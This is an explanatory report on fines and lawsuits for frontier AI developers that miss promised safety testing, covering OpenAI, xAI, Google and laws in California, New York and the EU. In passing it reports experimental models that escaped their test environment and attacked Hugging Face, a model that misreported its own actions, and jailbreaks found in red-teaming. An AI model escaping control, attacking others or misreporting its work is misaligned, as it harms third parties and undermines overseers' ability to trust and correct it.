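# Penalties for AI developers who miss promised safety work

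## What AI developers promise and why deadlines threaten it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promise that before they release a model, they will test it for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and add safeguards where the tests show a need. A safety deliverable is a piece of work that a developer has promised to finish by a date or before an event such as a release. At first, there was no penalty for breaking these promises. Legislators have since set fines for breaking some of them, and several plaintiffs have sued. It is still unclear whether fines or lawsuits can make a company keep its promises when a rival is about to launch and the testers want more time.

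### The work and the people who do it

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI (2023) adopted its first, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under it, testers rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. Developers describe a model's safety tests and their results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gives the rating rule at the top.

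The tests vary a lot in how much time and staff they need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a tier for models that could give someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. To find out whether a new model has reached that tier, testers start with quick evaluations that measure a stand-in for the danger and fit into almost any schedule. A low score can help rule the danger out, but a high score is inconclusive, so testers follow it with work that needs more people and time. Experts probe the model by hand, a practice known as red-teaming, and outside evaluators may run longer studies.

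OpenAI (2025) says that its preparedness team forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, that other teams research how to make models reliable, and that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff weighs the results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So leaders who are also responsible for the launch date decide whether to release a model, rather than the people who run the tests.

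### The promises, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 more than a dozen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including safety testing before release. According to a July 2024 Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, the White House meant the commitments to last until similar regulation came into force. They carried no penalty. A White House spokeswoman told the Post that the president expected companies to keep their word, and the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* pointed out that only the companies could ensure that they did. The companies went on to keep their commitments to very different degrees.

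A second set of promises followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also made an unusually strong promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Again, there was no penalty for breaking the promises, and the text allows a company to change its approach later so long as it explains the change in public.

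The third layer is the frameworks themselves, some of which, like OpenAI's, predate the Seoul summit. A framework has no penalty of its own, and the developer that wrote it can rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. Any adjustment must not raise the overall level of risk, a condition that The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned but many critics overlooked. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's safety work depend partly on what its least careful competitor does. Part of this layer now has legal backing. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which rest on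 statutes that carry fines.

The most recent promise came on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to four measures:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release;
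- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems.

The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. NDTV Profit noted that it also leaves open who picks the auditors and what standard they apply. That gap may matter as much as the missing penalties, because nobody can show that a company failed an audit if there is no standard for passing it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'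 accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive came to the meeting but did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord mentions that laws or regulations might later take over these steps.

### How a launch date squeezes a test

Executives pick a launch date first. Engineers then keep training and adjusting the model for as long as they can. The most informative tests need the finished model, or something close to it, so testing comes last, and any earlier delay leaves less time for it.

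Near a release deadline, everyone at the company can see the drawbacks of delaying a week for a safety test. Revenue starts a week later, a competitor may release first, and someone has to tell the customers. The benefit of the test is much harder to see, because the week looks wasted if the testers find nothing, and skipping the test looks like good judgment if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose one model in fifty has a serious flaw that an extra week of testing would catch. An executive who always skips that week will look right about forty-nine of the fifty models and save a week on each. The flawed model may well harm people outside the company, and the company then bears no financial loss from that harm unless a court, a regulator or a customer imposes one.

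### GPT-4o, May 2024

The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted in full, that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The testers fitted the evaluations into one week.

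A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a fuller and more favourable account. He said he had seen in April that time would be tight. He had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. He said one week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety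 work and would allow more time in future.

More than 100 outside red-teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch, according to OpenAI's submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The single week therefore refers only to the evaluations for catastrophic risk under OpenAI's new framework, not to all of the model's safety testing.

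On this evidence, OpenAI did the tests it had promised. But the deadline took away time to repeat a test with a strange result and time for the advisory group to think. The fallback plan was sensible because it gave executives something to launch on the day even if the tests went badly, but it depended on the testers recognising a bad result within the week. The public had to wait longer for the results. OpenAI's system card for the model is dated 8 August, about twelve weeks after the launch.

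Plaintiffs have since made harsher claims. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that the company moved the launch forward to come out a day before a Google release and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time (Fox Business, *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). Private plaintiffs made similar allegations in November 2025, including that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, 2026). The Post's article contains neither the Google claim nor the one about Altman. The Florida complaint also cites the preparedness team's admission that testing was "squeezed", but that quote comes from the Post's article, so the lawsuits add little independent confirmation of how long the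 testing lasted.

### Testing time since then

OpenAI's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed the report and one current tester's view that the change was reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified the model as o3 and reported that people involved complained of less thorough tests and too few resources. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

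That answer has some merit, because automated tests are faster and the number of days is a crude measure of how much testing was done. But automation speeds up quick evaluations far more than expert work, and the people who complained were doing the testing. Both articles rely on a single newspaper story with unnamed sources, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times later reported, in an article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that two employees had warned executives months earlier about weak monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on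 time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesperson said that the company took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. Here the deadline led to weaker protection around the tests rather than shorter tests, and other organisations were harmed before any product was released.

California has since sued, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

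However, developers do sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 28 September, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's new safety requirements slow the pace of its releases.

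Outside pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision on Astra, but the company also had ordinary commercial reasons to wait. The Hugging Face attack was already public, and California's attorney general had announced an investigation in August, though his subpoena came two days after the decision, according to the dates in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and he notes that the predecessor was less than a month old. Altman treated the decision as normal business, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. When a safety flaw also makes the product worse, a developer has a commercial reason to keep its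 safety promise. Any penalty faces a harder test with a model that customers would like but whose dangers fall on other people.

### How a penalty deters

Deterrence means preventing an act through the prospect of a penalty. How well it works depends on how large the penalty is, how likely it is and how soon it comes. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that someone imposes it. A $10 million fine that a regulator imposes in one case out of ten therefore has an expected value of $1 million. Speed matters because an executive deciding about a launch this month gives less weight to a fine that may arrive years later, perhaps under different management, than to a rival's launch next week. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Florida, the first US state to sue the company, filed its complaint in June 2026, and any penalty from that case will come later.

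## What counts as a missed safety deliverable

Before anyone can impose a penalty, someone has to show that the developer broke a promise. This is often difficult because developers write most of their safety promises themselves and hold most of the evidence about whether they kept them. If nobody can prove a breach, the expected penalty is close to zero, even if the fine is large.

A developer breaches a safety commitment if it does not deliver what the wording required by the time it was due. To prove a breach, an outsider has to show that the text in force at the time covered the model in question and that the developer did not do the work. The text is usually public, but most of the evidence about the model and the work stays inside the company.

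This definition is deliberately narrow. A developer can be careless without breaking a promise, and a penalty for carelessness needs another basis, such as a law that sets its own safety standard.

### Five things that resemble a breach

| What the developer did | Is it a breach? | What an outsider can prove from public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered late | Yes, if the promise named a date or an event. Delivering later ends the breach but does not erase it. | Nearly everything, if the deliverable is a publication. Very little, if it is internal work. |
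| Delivered part of the work | Yes, if the wording covered the missing part. | Gaps in a published report, but rarely gaps in the testing behind it. |
| Revised the promise before the deadline | No, if the developer was free to revise it. | The change itself, as long as someone kept the old version. |
| Reinterpreted the promise after the deadline | Only if the original wording required the missing work. | That two readings exist, but often not which one is right. |
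| Did the work badly | Only if the wording set a standard of quality. | Little, unless the developer publishes its methods and results. |

A company that changes a promise before it comes due has not broken it, even if the change is a bad one. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher classifies this as changing the rules, rather than evading or ignoring them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies and made one of the main allegations discussed below.

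But a revision does not undo an earlier breach. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its risk ratings. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the company ignored that promise. The April 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. If the commentary is right, OpenAI broke the old promise while it was in force, and the new wording applies only to later releases.

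Cases where a company reinterprets its promise are harder to judge, because the company can say it knows best what it meant. But outsiders rely on the words, and if the company's private intention settled the matter, a breach would be nearly impossible to prove. A fairer test is how an informed reader would have understood the promise when the company made it.

### xAI's missed dates

Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest example of late delivery. Under the Seoul commitments, it was due to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. That month it published a draft made up largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. It then missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final version, and published a more complete one in August.

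Gallagher calls the August version six months late, counting from the summit, but it was about three months late if the count starts on 10 May. Either way it was a breach, and anyone could prove it by comparing the promised date with the publication date.

The August framework soon led to a less clear-cut dispute. In the framework, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49%.

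Because the limit was a number, nobody could argue about whether xAI had exceeded it, so the dispute was over which models it covered. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is more dangerous in a coding model that acts on its own. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to exempt such models, but whether xAI committed a breach depends on whether the August text exempted them.

### Models released before their safety reports

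Publishing a system card after the model's release is a breach only if the company had promised the card by release day. The delay itself is easy to establish, since both the model and the card have public dates. OpenAI published its GPT-4o card about twelve weeks after the model, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its model card.

Promises about when to publish safety findings can be loose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) promises to keep publishing the company's findings "with each frontier model release" and cites GPT-4o as an example. GPT-4o's full system card came out twelve weeks after the model. Either "with" allows a delay of that length, or a brief statement at launch is enough and the full card can follow at any time. Under both readings, OpenAI could sell a model for months before outsiders saw the details of its tests.

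Google released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning, on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a jump of that size seems to qualify.

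When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done additional safety evaluations before launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then unannounced.

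That inference is plausible, but it would not establish a breach. Gallagher quotes a promise to evaluate, and Google says it did so. Outsiders can prove the release date, the scores and the absence of a published report, but not that Google skipped a test whose results it had not promised to publish.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was to work on controlling AI systems that might otherwise turn against people. The team allegedly received only 1% to 2%. One of its researchers said most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI later dissolved the team, whose head, Jan Leike, left in May 2024.

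How much of its pledge OpenAI delivered depends on what the percentage is measured against and over what period. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Florida describes the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, with neither limit. The difference helps OpenAI a little. Its stock of chips was growing, so 2% of a later total would be more than 2% of the 2023 amount, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

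Even so, OpenAI would have needed ten times its 2023 computing power for 2% of the new total to equal 20% of the 2023 total. It could also have planned to provide most of the promised computing power in later years, but it closed the team that was supposed to use it. To keep the pledge, OpenAI would have to count alignment research by other teams, and it is unclear whether the wording allows that.

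The public cannot check this, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its computing power. Florida took the figures in its complaint from an April 2026 New Yorker article, so the complaint is not a second source. A court could order OpenAI to hand over its records, which may be the only way to settle the question.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for instance, automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its safety framework required at that level, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). California had made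 such frameworks binding in January, so the allegation could in principle lead to a fine.

The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The table lists the risk at each capability level in one column and the required safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) when it deploys the model internally on a large scale. The entry has no other condition. In the risk column, however, OpenAI describes how a model able to get around its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

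OpenAI says the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called its wording "ambiguous", said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and promised to clarify this in future versions. It also said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing process and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

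Critics rejected this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

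OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the risk column gives the reason for the safeguards, and a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to sabotage its developer. When the framework was new, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* already described the role of long-range autonomy as unclear, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity later. It concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. But it also took cyber capability to be the only clear trigger, which is the critics' reading.

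Another part of the framework also counts against OpenAI. It lists arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Under the framework, that argument belongs in a safeguards report, which the Safety Advisory Group would review. OpenAI instead used it to explain why it did not need the safeguards at all. The company also acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's activity only after it occurred, would not be adequate for such a report.

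The Midas Project has the better case on the plain wording. To prove it, the group would also have to show that OpenAI had deployed the model internally on a large scale, since the requirement does not depend on public release. The system card helps because OpenAI describes in it a large monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex through its standard tools.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. CAISI, a US government testing centre, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested the model's ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

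The evidence is weak and nobody had a test that could settle whether the model has autonomy, so whichever side has the burden of proof is likely to lose. OpenAI has that burden if the safeguards apply unless the model lacks autonomy, but its critics have it if the safeguards apply only when the model has autonomy. The vague wording therefore helped OpenAI, both by leaving the rule open to argument and by leaving it unclear who had to produce the evidence.

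After events in July 2026, part of that defence no longer holds for later models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face had operated on their own for days. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards would seem to apply even on the company's own reading, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were.

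Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The wording makes this claim hard to settle too. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, but Johnston himself doubted whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. A model can also reach it by attacking a well-defended target in a new way when given only a general goal. That seems closer to what happened, but people can disagree about what is new and what is well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and promised a technical report after its review.

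### What a compliance score measures

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments that companies first made to the White House in 2023 into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving a company a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described.

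The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst at securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Different versions and passages of the paper give averages between 52% and 54%, and one passage gives 22.9% for weights, but the individual company scores fit 52% and 17%.)

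A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the scores don't show that companies broke 48% of their promises. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. This matters most for model weights, where a company may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. Some companies also had few models to secure.

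The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

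More importantly for missed deliverables, the scores barely measure time or quality. Whether a company tests its own models is a yes-or-no question, so a week of testing gets the same score as six months. The researchers also excluded press reports and leaks, which revealed the rushed tests of GPT-4o to the public. OpenAI's 83% is therefore compatible with all of its former staff's complaints, though it does show that OpenAI documents its safety work better than most companies do.

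Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 75.6%. That may be the most useful number for anyone who wants to enforce such promises. The researchers had to discuss the other 117 cases with their colleagues, and vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements. They were careful and had no stake in the result, while a company defending itself against a fine would have far more reason to disagree. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. That would prevent much of the argument, though companies would have to agree to those terms when they make the promise.

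### A four-week test in two days

Suppose a developer's framework promises certain tests before each release but sets no minimum time for them. The staff plan to spend four weeks on the tests. Then a rival announces a launch, and the developer finishes them in two days. Is this a breach?

Under the definition used here, a developer that tests for less than its planned four weeks has not missed a deliverable, as long as it ran every test its promise required. The four weeks were an internal plan that the developer never promised to anyone. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, requires a set of automated evaluations for every covered model before deployment but sets no minimum time for them.

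There are good reasons not to treat speed alone as a breach. With enough computers, a developer might do four weeks of automated testing in two days and lose nothing. Hours are a poor measure of human testing, too. In one exercise for GPT-5.3-Codex, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests) and found six complete ones. OpenAI reported in the system card that the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours.

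The answer changes if the developer saved time by leaving out something the text required. OpenAI's framework, for example, describes evaluations that try to approximate the most a determined attacker could get out of a model. If two days allowed only a superficial attempt, the developer delivered part of the work at best. An outsider would struggle to prove this, because the evidence would be in test logs and staff members' memories. If the developer then told the public it had fully tested the model, it might also have made a misleading statement about its compliance, which California's law prohibits separately.

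The dispute over GPT-4o is close to this example. Besides objecting to the single week of testing, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified experts and outside auditors. Florida is suing under a consumer-protection law, so it may not have to prove a breach of the framework. If it did, it would have to name a required test that OpenAI left out and show that GPT-4o counted as a high-risk system, although OpenAI had rated its risk low enough for release. The single week of testing would not be enough to prove a breach. The developer in the thought experiment is at even less risk of a penalty. It gains 26 days on its rival, but as long as it completed the listed tests, it has broken no promise that anyone could penalise.

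## Which legal penalties exist and how they have been used

Governments have three main ways to penalise a developer that breaks a safety promise. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union sets legal duties and offers a voluntary code that developers can follow as one way to show compliance. US states can sue under their consumer protection laws if a company misled the public about its safety work. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have penalised a developer for missed safety work under any of these laws.

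| Law | What triggers a penalty | Who enforces it | Maximum | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking the company's own framework, not publishing or reporting what the law requires, or misleading the public | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known penalty case |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same failures | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
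| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models, or obstructing the regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | First requests for information in August 2026, no known fine |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | State attorney general, among others | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus court orders | Suit against OpenAI, no ruling yet |

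### Laws that make a framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, contains the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The state does not decide which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

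SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer that promises a test in its framework and skips it to meet a launch date has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. But this duty covers only the framework. OpenAI, for example, announced its pledge of computing power for its superalignment team separately. If a company broke a similar pledge today, the state could use SB 53 against it only by showing that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

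A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this rule would let executives drop an inconvenient test, release the model and publish the change up to a month later. A court might well hold the company to the version that was public on launch day, but the law does not specify which version applies.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they release a new frontier model. A system card is enough. For any model above the computing threshold, a twelve-week wait like the one for GPT-4o's card would now break the law, unless the company published an adequate summary at launch. The deadline also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but this may not settle disputes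 like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think, because each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so if a developer skips three promised tests before one release, the maximum could be $1 million or $3 million, depending on whether a court counts releases or tests. Developers below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report with each frontier model and report serious incidents, but they face no fine under this section if they don't.

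Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. The exemption could help a company accused of misleading the public if its framework is ambiguous, as OpenAI called its own in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It does not cover violations of the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still have to pay a penalty.

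SB 53 helps the attorney general get evidence from inside a company by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general, or punish them for doing so. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, which may exclude some of the people a developer hires to test a model.

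The incident-reporting rules have a larger gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A developer may therefore have no duty to report a model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone.

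On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and by imposing stronger cybersecurity rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that this was a change of position, because OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for them, but that the safeguards might still be necessary.

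In 2025, OpenAI argued that large firms could absorb the cost of regulation while young companies often could not. Its proposal would affect enforcement mainly by giving the attorney general more duties to enforce. The changes that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would not raise the $1 million maximum penalty.

On 18 November, California recommended new legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

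There is little sign so far of enforcement under SB 53. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex dates from February 2026 and has not led to any known penalty case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law in general.

### New York's version

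New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and requires developers to publish the same kind of framework and comply with it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, under *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026). As in California, private plaintiffs cannot sue over a violation. An earlier version of the law set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Legislators in New York and California both cut the maximum for a first violation to a tenth of the original figure.

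New York's penalties differ from California's mainly in their higher maximum for later violations, which could matter for a developer that releases several models a year. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. But the RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, so regulators there may find it harder to learn about skipped tests. From January, a developer that doesn't follow its framework could be penalized in both states for the same failure, for a combined maximum of $2 million for a first violation.

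New York also has a daily penalty, but it applies to disclosure statements rather than late safety work. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large developer must file a disclosure statement every two years and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for a missing safety test would depend on a lawsuit.

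### The EU's legal duty and voluntary code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with large-scale dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by achieving the same things another way, as Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

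A company that signs the code and then skips a test the code calls for may still be complying with the law, but it loses its simplest way to prove that. It would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, that it met its legal duty some other way. A developer also cannot remove that duty by editing its own framework. The EU's approach is stronger in that respect than California's, where the state enforces whatever the company has chosen to promise.

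For an intentional or negligent breach, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to a legal briefing published by Mondaq, so a long delay could lead to a larger fine than a short one.

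The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand technical documents, run its own model evaluations and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). In serious cases it can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because 29 August was a Saturday, and Mätzler works with the kind of company that receives these requests and says they were sent three weeks after the powers took effect.

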